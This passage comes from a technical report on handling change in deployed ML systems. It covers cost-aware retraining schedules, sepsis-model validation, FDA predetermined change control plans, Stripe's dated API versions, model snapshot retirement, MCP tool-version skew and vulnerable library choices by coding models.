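The simple rule considers one decision at a time, but retraining today also affects whether it will be worth retraining next month. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add up the cost of a whole schedule:

$$\text{cost} = \alpha n + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the team retrains, $e_t$ is the error rate in period $t$ of the most recently trained model, and $\alpha$ is the cost of one retraining. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, one retraining counts as much as getting 10% of one period's predictions wrong.

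Regol and colleagues prove a bound that gives a quick check on whether retraining can be worthwhile. If training on one more period of data never changes the error rate in any period by more than $L$, the best schedule retrains at most $T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$ times. With $T = 8$ periods, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $L = 0.01$, this number is negative, so the team should never retrain.

The method chooses a schedule by forecasting how accurate each model would be in each future period, including models that nobody has trained yet. It uses a simple linear regression, fitted to a record of how earlier models performed in later periods, to predict the error rate from the training date, the date of use, the gap between them and measures of how much the data have shifted. Since the forecasts are uncertain, the method estimates a range of total costs for retraining now and for waiting. It then finds the cost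 that each option's total should stay below 95% of the time and picks the option with the lower figure.

Regol and colleagues compared the method with three detectors that retrain whenever they find a shift, and with three versions of CARA, an earlier method that takes costs into account. The tests used two artificial datasets and five real ones, covering electricity prices, flight delays, fake reviews, game reviews and wildlife photographs. The table shows results for electricity prices. Perfect foresight means the best schedule someone could have chosen if they had known all the future error rates.

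| Method | Retrainings, $\alpha$ = 0.9 | Accuracy | Cost | Retrainings, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift detector (ADWIN, 5% level) | 1.0 | 70% | 3.27 | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0.0 | 65% | 2.78 | 0.3 | 66% | 2.73 |
| Forecasting method | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.0 | 66% | 2.68 | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 |

When retraining was expensive, the best choice was to keep the stale model, with an accuracy of 66%. When retraining was cheap, doing it frequently raised accuracy to 83%. The shift detector behaved the same way in both cases because it doesn't take cost into account. The forecasting method adjusted to the cost, but it retrained too rarely when retraining was cheap and achieved only about 60% of the possible saving.

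Across a range of retraining costs, the forecasting method had the lowest average cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA was slightly better on flight delays. The forecasting method's margin over the next-best method ranged from 18% on wildlife photographs to about 0.1% on fake reviews, and was 5% on electricity prices. In the main tests, the method had a record of models from several earlier periods, which a newly deployed system lacks.

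Infrequent retraining can give much of the benefit of yearly retraining. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, predicted defaults on American loans issued from 2010 to 2018. A model they never updated had a mean AUROC of 0.608, and one they retrained every year had 0.661. A single well-timed retraining, with two adjustments to the predicted probabilities, gave 0.641. They chose the triggers for these updates using data from the whole nine-year period, so a lender without the later data might have timed the retraining less well.

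### When the right answer has changed

The drawbacks of retraining are a poor reason to avoid it when nothing else can restore the model's accuracy. Katz describes a shop whose forecasting model has learned that a 20% discount multiplies sales by 2.5. Then a competitor starts running frequent promotions, and the same discount multiplies sales by only 1.6. For a discounted product that normally sells 100 units, the model predicts 250 and the shop sells 160. A compatibility layer has nothing to translate here, and pinning the model would preserve the wrong prediction. An engineer could scale the forecasts down by hand, but would have to estimate the right amount from recent sales, which is already a small form of retraining.

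Negative flips can also be misleading in such cases. If the new model predicts 160 where the old one predicted 250, this will appear as a negative flip on a test set from before the competitor arrived. A team has to check flips against current answers, or it may reject a model that has learned what changed.

However, current answers can arrive late. In another of Katz's examples, a travel company's model expects 60% of customers to have booked by 30 days before arrival. Customers begin to book later, and the true share falls to 40%. When 400 customers have booked, the model predicts a total of about 667, but 1,000 will come. The company learns the total a month later, when it may be too late to hire staff or change prices. Katz recommends watching how far ahead customers book, which can reveal the change sooner. But fewer early bookings could also mean that fewer people will travel, so they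 are as ambiguous as the music service's drop in recorded listening.

Lenders can wait much longer to learn how their loans turn out. Rahman and Tabassum trained each year's model on loans from the three previous years as though the outcomes were already known. A real lender would have to leave out many recent loans or count some that will later default as good. Rahman and Tabassum also note that a shift in a model's scores may require a lender's risk committee and regulators to approve new cut-offs, even if the model has improved.

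A retrained model also needs fresh validation. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, built software to do this and tried it on a sepsis model. Each time they retrained the model, the software tested the new version on the same 4,067 patients, whose records were never used for training. The original version had caught 72.3% of sepsis cases. In one round, the researchers added records from another hospital, and the new version caught 70.2%. That was above the fixed safety limit but more than 1.5 points below the original, so the software sent the new version for clinical review. In another round, they added 25,000 corrupted records, and the share of cases caught fell to 42.8%. The software rejected that version, although its AUROC had fallen only from the original's 0.922 to 0.912.

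The researchers chose these thresholds for illustration and staged the failures. The test also compares totals, so a new version that caught 72.3% of cases would pass even if it missed many patients the old one had caught and found others instead. Counting flips on the same 4,067 patients would reveal this with little extra work. But testing on a fixed group can't show whether a model still suits today's patients, and retraining on new data can damage older abilities, as it did for the web agents. A careful team would therefore test on both old and recent cases.

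### Approving medical updates in advance

Updates to AI models in medical devices can also require regulatory review. By June 2026, according to Afdideh and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, and manufacturers generally keep these models fixed after authorisation. Significant changes normally require a new submission to the FDA. Since December 2022, US law has offered an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one.

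The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't use a plan to sell a deficient product and fix it later. The FDA may also require the plan to include performance standards for the changed device and list whom the manufacturer will notify if it doesn't work as intended.

Many devices reach the American market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, called the predicate. The law allows only the original version of a device to serve as a predicate, not a version changed under a plan. This prevents a chain in which each new device is compared with one that has already changed since the FDA reviewed it.

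FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan include a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The full guidance divides the methods into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The recommendations are not legally binding and apply to all three main routes to market.

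A manufacturer of a sepsis alarm might plan to retrain it once a year on recent patients, using the same inputs, and to release the new version only if it catches at least as many cases without raising more false alarms. Any change must stay within the device's intended use, as Healthcare Dive reports, so the manufacturer couldn't use the plan to turn the alarm into a test for another disease. Departures from the plan still require a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. A plan therefore suits changes that a manufacturer can foresee, such as gradual ageing or a scheduled move to new diagnosis codes. It helps less with a pandemic, which may need a repair that nobody planned.

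The rules also leave manufacturers to decide when to update. Afdideh and colleagues point out that neither American nor European rules specify which measurements should trigger an update or a return to the old version, or at what thresholds. The EU's AI Act allows some changes that a manufacturer has documented in advance, but the EU has no full equivalent of the American plan. It also remains unclear which changes are substantial enough to need a new assessment.

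Few American manufacturers have adopted predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a study of devices from 2023 to 2025 in which most manufacturers had no such plan. The researchers call this a missed opportunity to improve the devices.

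## Dated versions and translation layers in software services

Companies that sell online services were dealing with disruptive updates long before language models existed. They want to improve their software, but their customers' programs depend on how it works today. Stripe, for example, processes payments for other businesses. To charge a card or start a subscription, a business's program sends Stripe a request with particular field names and permitted values, and Stripe sends back a response. The rules for these messages make up Stripe's application programming interface (API). When Stripe changes the API in a way that could break existing programs, it publishes a new version labelled with the date and keeps the earlier ones available for years.

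### How customers stay on an old version

Stripe assigns each account the version that is current when the account makes its first request. A program can override this by including a line such as `Stripe-Version: 2026-11-18.endive` in a request, which names the latest version listed in Stripe's *Versioning* in early December 2026. In *Upgrade your integration*, Stripe recommends naming a version in the program's code instead of relying on the account's setting. Stripe's response then uses the same version.

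Since September 2024, Stripe has published monthly releases that shouldn't break anything and, twice a year, a major release that can. Stripe's *Changelog* lists at least 28 breaking changes in the major release of 30 September 2026. One renamed a filter from `countries` to `country`, and another changed the default settings for one of Stripe's services. Changing a default can do as much damage as changing a name, because a program that relies on the default can send the same valid request as before and get a different result.

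Stripe doesn't upgrade customers to new versions automatically. One of its engineers explains in *Why Doesn't Stripe Automatically Upgrade API Versions?* that the company can see which requests a program makes, but not which parts of the responses it uses. For example, when Stripe stopped including the full details of disputes with each charge by default, it couldn't tell whose programs needed them. Few customers upgrade without a reason, so most old versions stay in use indefinitely.

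### One request through the layers

In *Move fast, don't break your API* (2014), Stripe engineer Amber Feng shows how checks for old versions can clutter a program, then presents a tidier design with four layers. The first converts an old request to the current form, the second carries it out, the third builds the response in the current form, and the fourth converts that response to the form the customer expects.

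A change Stripe made in October 2019 shows what the layers have to do. Stripe customers can schedule future changes to a subscription, and a field called `renewal_behavior` determined what happened when the schedule ended. Stripe renamed the field `end_behavior` and replaced its value `none` with `cancel` (*Renames and updates subscription schedule renewal properties*, 2019). The changelog gives this mapping but not the code behind it, so the table is a reconstruction based on Feng's layers.

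| Stage | Field and value |
|---|---|
| The customer's program sends a request in the old version | `renewal_behavior = none` |
| The first layer converts the request | `end_behavior = cancel` |
| The current code creates the schedule and builds a response | `end_behavior = cancel` |
| The last layer converts the response | `renewal_behavior = none` |

The customer's program never has to handle the new name. But the old field allowed both `none` and `cancel`, which complicates the final conversion. If both become `cancel` on the way in, the last layer can't restore the original value without a record of what the customer sent, just as a crosswalk can't recover which of several merged diagnosis codes a doctor used. Stripe also warns that customers who write `none` in the old version and read it back in the new one get `cancel`.

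The same release removed a feature, which is harder to translate than a renaming. Customers on the new version can no longer choose `renew`, but schedules that already have this value still show it. No new value replaces it, so Stripe's current system must still recognise `renew`.

*How should Stripe deprecate APIs?*, an account of the company's policy in about 2016, describes a single up-to-date implementation with a series of conversions on top. A request that is three breaking changes behind goes through three conversions on the way in, and its response goes through them in reverse. Engineers add one conversion for each new breaking change. If they had written a separate translator from each old version straight to the current one, they would have to revise every translator each time. Stripe already had 65 versions when Feng gave the talk.

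### Keeping a model's surroundings fixed

An organisation that uses AI can apply the same methods to the software and data its model works with. A software team can pin the library releases that its coding model was trained on. A hospital can ask its supplier to keep exporting records in the old format, and an agent's operator can install one release of a tool server and stay on it. The developer of the railway tool could copy Stripe and accept `fromStation` from agents with the old definition and `origin` from agents with the new one.

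Such a layer could handle many of the changes made to real services. Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who developed the check-and-repair layer for tool calls, examined 11 changelog entries from Stripe and the software company Notion. Six were changes to documentation, parameters or data formats like the ones in their tests. Three involved adding or merging neighbouring tools or services, and two were larger restructurings. The sample is too small to give reliable proportions.

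Stripe treats new optional request parameters as backwards-compatible, according to *Breaking changes in JSON APIs*. This rule works less well for agents than for ordinary programs, because an agent may fill in the parameters, as GPT-5.4 did with the railway tool's price limits. So for agents, the developer would also have to version the tool's description and its optional parameters.

Customers also don't always control their own version pins, because a company between them and Stripe may stop supporting an old version before Stripe does. Spreedly, which connects businesses to Stripe and other payment services, will use Stripe's February 2025 version by default until 21 January 2027. Its customers can try an April 2026 version early, but Spreedly warns in *Update Stripe Payment Intent Version to Dahlia* that anyone who hasn't adapted by the deadline will experience failures.

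### Keeping the model fixed

A customer can instead pin the model to a named snapshot released by the AI company. The snapshot's parameters stay the same, so an upgrade can't introduce negative flips before the customer chooses to switch. Some names contain a date, such as OpenAI's `gpt-5-2025-08-07` and Anthropic's `claude-opus-4-1-20250805`, although Anthropic's newer models have names without dates, such as `claude-opus-5-5`.

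OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants and image generators. It may give only about two weeks for previews, and it reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal compliance. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. The table shows four recent cases, with each snapshot's age at shutdown counted from the date in its name.

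| Snapshot | Notice | Shutdown | Length of notice | Age at shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 29 months |
| `claude-opus-4-1-20250805` | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 2 months | 12 months |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 2 months | 14 months |

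OpenAI gave half the notice for shutting down GPT-4o that it promises for generally available models, and its list gives no reason. A developer complained on the OpenAI community forum that the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shutdowns came "without required notice". Anthropic gives an earliest retirement date for its newest models, which for Claude Fable 5.2 is a year after release.

These periods are short compared with Stripe's. A customer who pinned a model for a three-year project would have to replace it at least once. After Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail. OpenAI and Anthropic both advise customers to test the replacement on their own tasks before switching. OpenAI may also sell some customers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its shutdown date.

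The difference between Stripe and the AI companies is partly technical. Stripe can keep an old version available by translating its requests for the current system. No comparable layer can turn a new model's answers into exactly those the old model would have given, so the supplier has to keep running the old model. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. It has committed to preserving their parameters and hopes to make past models available again eventually, but customers whose products depend on a retired model cannot use it in the meantime.

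The interface to a pinned model can also change, even if the model doesn't. All models on Anthropic's API used to accept `temperature`, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any non-default value, and the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects the setting for every model. Anthropic recommends using the prompt to guide the model's behaviour instead. A compatibility layer can remove the setting to prevent an error, but it can't reproduce the setting's effect exactly.

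### What MCP's version number leaves out

AI applications and MCP servers also negotiate a protocol version, which settles the form of their messages, such as whether they need an opening exchange. Stripe's version, by contrast, determines what the fields of a request mean. The protocol version doesn't identify the release of any tool, and a tool call doesn't record which definition the model had read or which release of the server should carry out the call. A developer could therefore change every tool on a server while the negotiated version stayed the same.

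This gap can cause a failure even when the agent makes no mistake. Kim and Kang describe such a failure in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (September 2026), using GitHub's server, which lets agents manage code repositories. The server's tool for creating repositories makes them private by default in release 1.4.0 but public by default in release 1.3.0. Suppose an agent reads the 1.4.0 definition, wants a private repository and correctly leaves out the `private` setting. While the call waits for a person's approval, the operator finds a fault in 1.4.0 and goes back to 1.3.0. The person approves the call, which is still valid, and the server creates a public repository.

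Kim and Kang reproduced this by running two copies of each release behind software that sent each call to one of the four at random. Whenever a call based on the 1.4.0 definition reached a 1.3.0 server, the server sent a request to create a public repository, which the researchers recorded without creating a real one. They also tested the model GPT-5.6-sol with an invented tool whose default changed while calls to it waited for permission. All 12 delayed calls took effect under the new default.

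Two precautions worked in the GitHub tests. Sending each call to the release whose definition the agent had read removed the mismatch. Writing `private: true` in the call kept the repository private under either release. An application could have its agent explicitly set every parameter whose default matters, though someone would have to identify those parameters.

That doesn't help when two releases treat the same explicit instruction differently. Release 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database tool, changed data even in read-only mode, while 0.22.6 rejected the same call. An older release of a tool for the version-control program Git created a file in response to a call that a newer release rejected. The relevant definitions were identical in both releases of the Git tool, so comparing them would not have revealed the difference.

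### Checking a call against a replacement release

Kim and Kang propose a check called formation-consistent dispatch. When the model writes a call, the application saves the definition the model used and the identity of the server release behind it. The software then applies human-reviewed rules to the source code of a possible replacement to work out what that release would do with the call. It records the replacement as acceptable only if every effect it finds fits what the call was meant to do.

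The call runs on its original release if that release is still available. The replacement can take over only after the original has retired, and a final check confirms that the right release is about to act. If neither release is available, the application needs a new call and, where its rules require it, a new approval. Let $e$ be the original release and $S$ the set of recorded replacements, which contains one release at most. The releases allowed to carry out the call at time $t$, written $A(t)$, satisfy

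$$A(t_2) \subseteq A(t_1) \subseteq \{e\} \cup S \quad \text{whenever } t_2 \ge t_1$$

The set can shrink while the call waits, but it can't grow. If an engineer later finds that another release is compatible, that release can handle new calls but not the one already waiting.

The researchers compared this check with simpler rules on six waiting calls. The replacement release would have kept the result private for three and made it public for the other three.

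| Rule | Safe calls completed | Unsafe calls completed |
|---|---|---|
| Run only on the original release | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Reject the replacement release for all calls | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Accept the replacement release for all calls | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Check each call | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Pinning calls to their original release prevented every change of meaning but kept them from running on the replacement. Checking each call avoided this trade-off. Six calls are too few to estimate how often the check would succeed in practice, but they show that one release can be safe for some calls and unsafe for others.

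The amount of human work is uncertain too. Kim and Kang wrote rules for four sets of tools and applied them to 32 official releases. The rules handled 29 without changes, and the software flagged the other three for review. But someone has to write the rules for each tool, and they cover only the kinds of effect and code structure that their author specified. For a private repository, filling in the setting explicitly takes much less work.

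### The upkeep of old versions

Stripe's customers avoid much of the work of adapting to API changes because Stripe does it for them. Under its policy of about 2016, engineers who changed the API also had to update the conversions between versions, and Stripe would make customers alter a working program only if it had no choice. It required such a change when an encryption protocol no longer met the payment-card industry's security rules. Stripe accepted the expense partly because it expected stability to keep customers. A hospital's IT department or the volunteer developer of a free MCP server doesn't have that commercial reason.

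An engineer interviewed by API Evangelist (2024) called the burden of versioning "incredibly steep" and warned companies to be careful before starting. The engineer's main example was stored data, since a customer may create something in version 1 and get errors when using it in version 3, or the reverse. The conversion of `none` to `cancel` is a mild case of this problem, because Stripe has to handle what customers stored as well as what they send.

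Translation layers may also not completely hide old behaviour. InfoQ, summarising a talk about Stripe's API, reports that the number of separate compatibility checks grew drastically over time and describes the approach as "fundamentally leaky". More recently, Stripe introduced a second family of interfaces with a different internal format, so its teams had to support both. They ended preview support for the new family in one developer tool because it took too much maintenance. For the older family, Stripe still can't easily regenerate descriptions of past versions, so it saves a copy of each description at release and can't add later improvements to those copies.

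An old version that depends on a translation layer can also change by accident, because it runs on current code. A pinned library is safer because the team can keep the exact files. Stripe's newer system flags changes to past versions before engineers release an update, which the company has found especially useful for catching unintended changes. A customer pinned to a version that relies on translation still needs to monitor its results.

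Going back to an old version doesn't necessarily undo a change either. In *Escaping Version Skew*, Ostrow (2026) describes a partly completed update in which old and new copies of a program shared stored data, but the old copies couldn't read what the new ones had written. When engineers reversed the update, errors increased because more old copies were trying to read that data. Ostrow, an engineer at OpenAI, adds that a program may be able to read data but not handle it correctly, so engineers should also check the rules the program relies on.

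### Pinned releases with known flaws

A team that stays on an old release also keeps its security flaws. In the Git and DBHub cases, the newer release behaved more safely, so pinning the older one to avoid surprises would have left the flaw in place.

Language models often choose library releases with known vulnerabilities when they write code. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks taken from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow and asked them to name the release of each library their code needed. Depending on the model, at least one release had a publicly known vulnerability in 37% to 56% of the tasks for which the model named releases. Of the vulnerable releases, 63% to 75% had flaws rated high or critical.

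Between 72% and 91% of these flaws were already public before the model's knowledge cutoff, and the rest were disclosed too late for the model to know about them. The models tended to choose the same few popular releases, which were 9 to 31 months older than the cutoff. Coding models similarly tend to use familiar function calls.

The chosen releases often didn't work with the code either. When the models named releases in comments beside the code, only 20% to 63% of the results installed and passed an automatic compatibility check. In tests that ran the code, 6% to 49% passed. The researchers traced the installation failures to the choice of release rather than faults in the code. Compatibility was also much lower with recent versions of Python than with moderately old ones, by more than 50 percentage points for some models.

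A listed vulnerability doesn't prove that a program is open to attack, because the program may never use the faulty part of the library. Newer releases aren't always safe. Wang and colleagues cite a figure that one in five releases in Python's public archive in 2025 was associated with a serious vulnerability. They balanced their tasks across libraries, so popular libraries count for less in the results than they do in everyday programming. The study measures the releases that models choose, and a team that picked and reviewed its own library versions might do better.

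Telling the models to choose safe versions did not meaningfully help, but supplying version limits from an outside source substantially reduced both vulnerabilities and compatibility failures. A team can therefore keep its versions pinned while software checks them against current vulnerability records, and move to a repaired release when necessary. Each move can break code that the coding model wrote for the old release, so the team has to retest the program.

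### How versioning compares with retraining

None of these studies compared versioning with retraining. Kim and Kang compared rules for handling a waiting call, and Wang and colleagues compared ways of choosing a library release. Chattopadhyay and colleagues didn't compare their repair layer with a model trained on the changed definitions. Stripe's long experience shows that a company can keep old interfaces working, but the programs that use them are mostly ordinary software, not AI models.

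The Toronto hospital study came closer to a direct comparison. After event names changed, a model trained from scratch made somewhat more accurate predictions than the description-based model with its main network frozen and only its final classifiers refitted. The result comes from one hospital's records and doesn't show what would happen with an agent's tools or a payment service.

When a field has simply been renamed, the argument for translation is based on the earlier identity $h(g(x)) = x$. Engineers need to test only whether the translation layer is correct, whereas retraining the model might introduce negative flips.

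The argument is weaker for changes that a layer can't reverse, and for a pinned model whose replacement is better overall. In those cases, the choice depends on how many old answers an update would break, how many it would correct, and how much upkeep the old version needs. A direct test would put the same model through the same series of changes under pinning, translation and retraining, and record accuracy, negative flips and engineers' time for each. It would have to run for several years, because a translation layer takes little work to maintain when it contains one conversion and much more when it contains 65.
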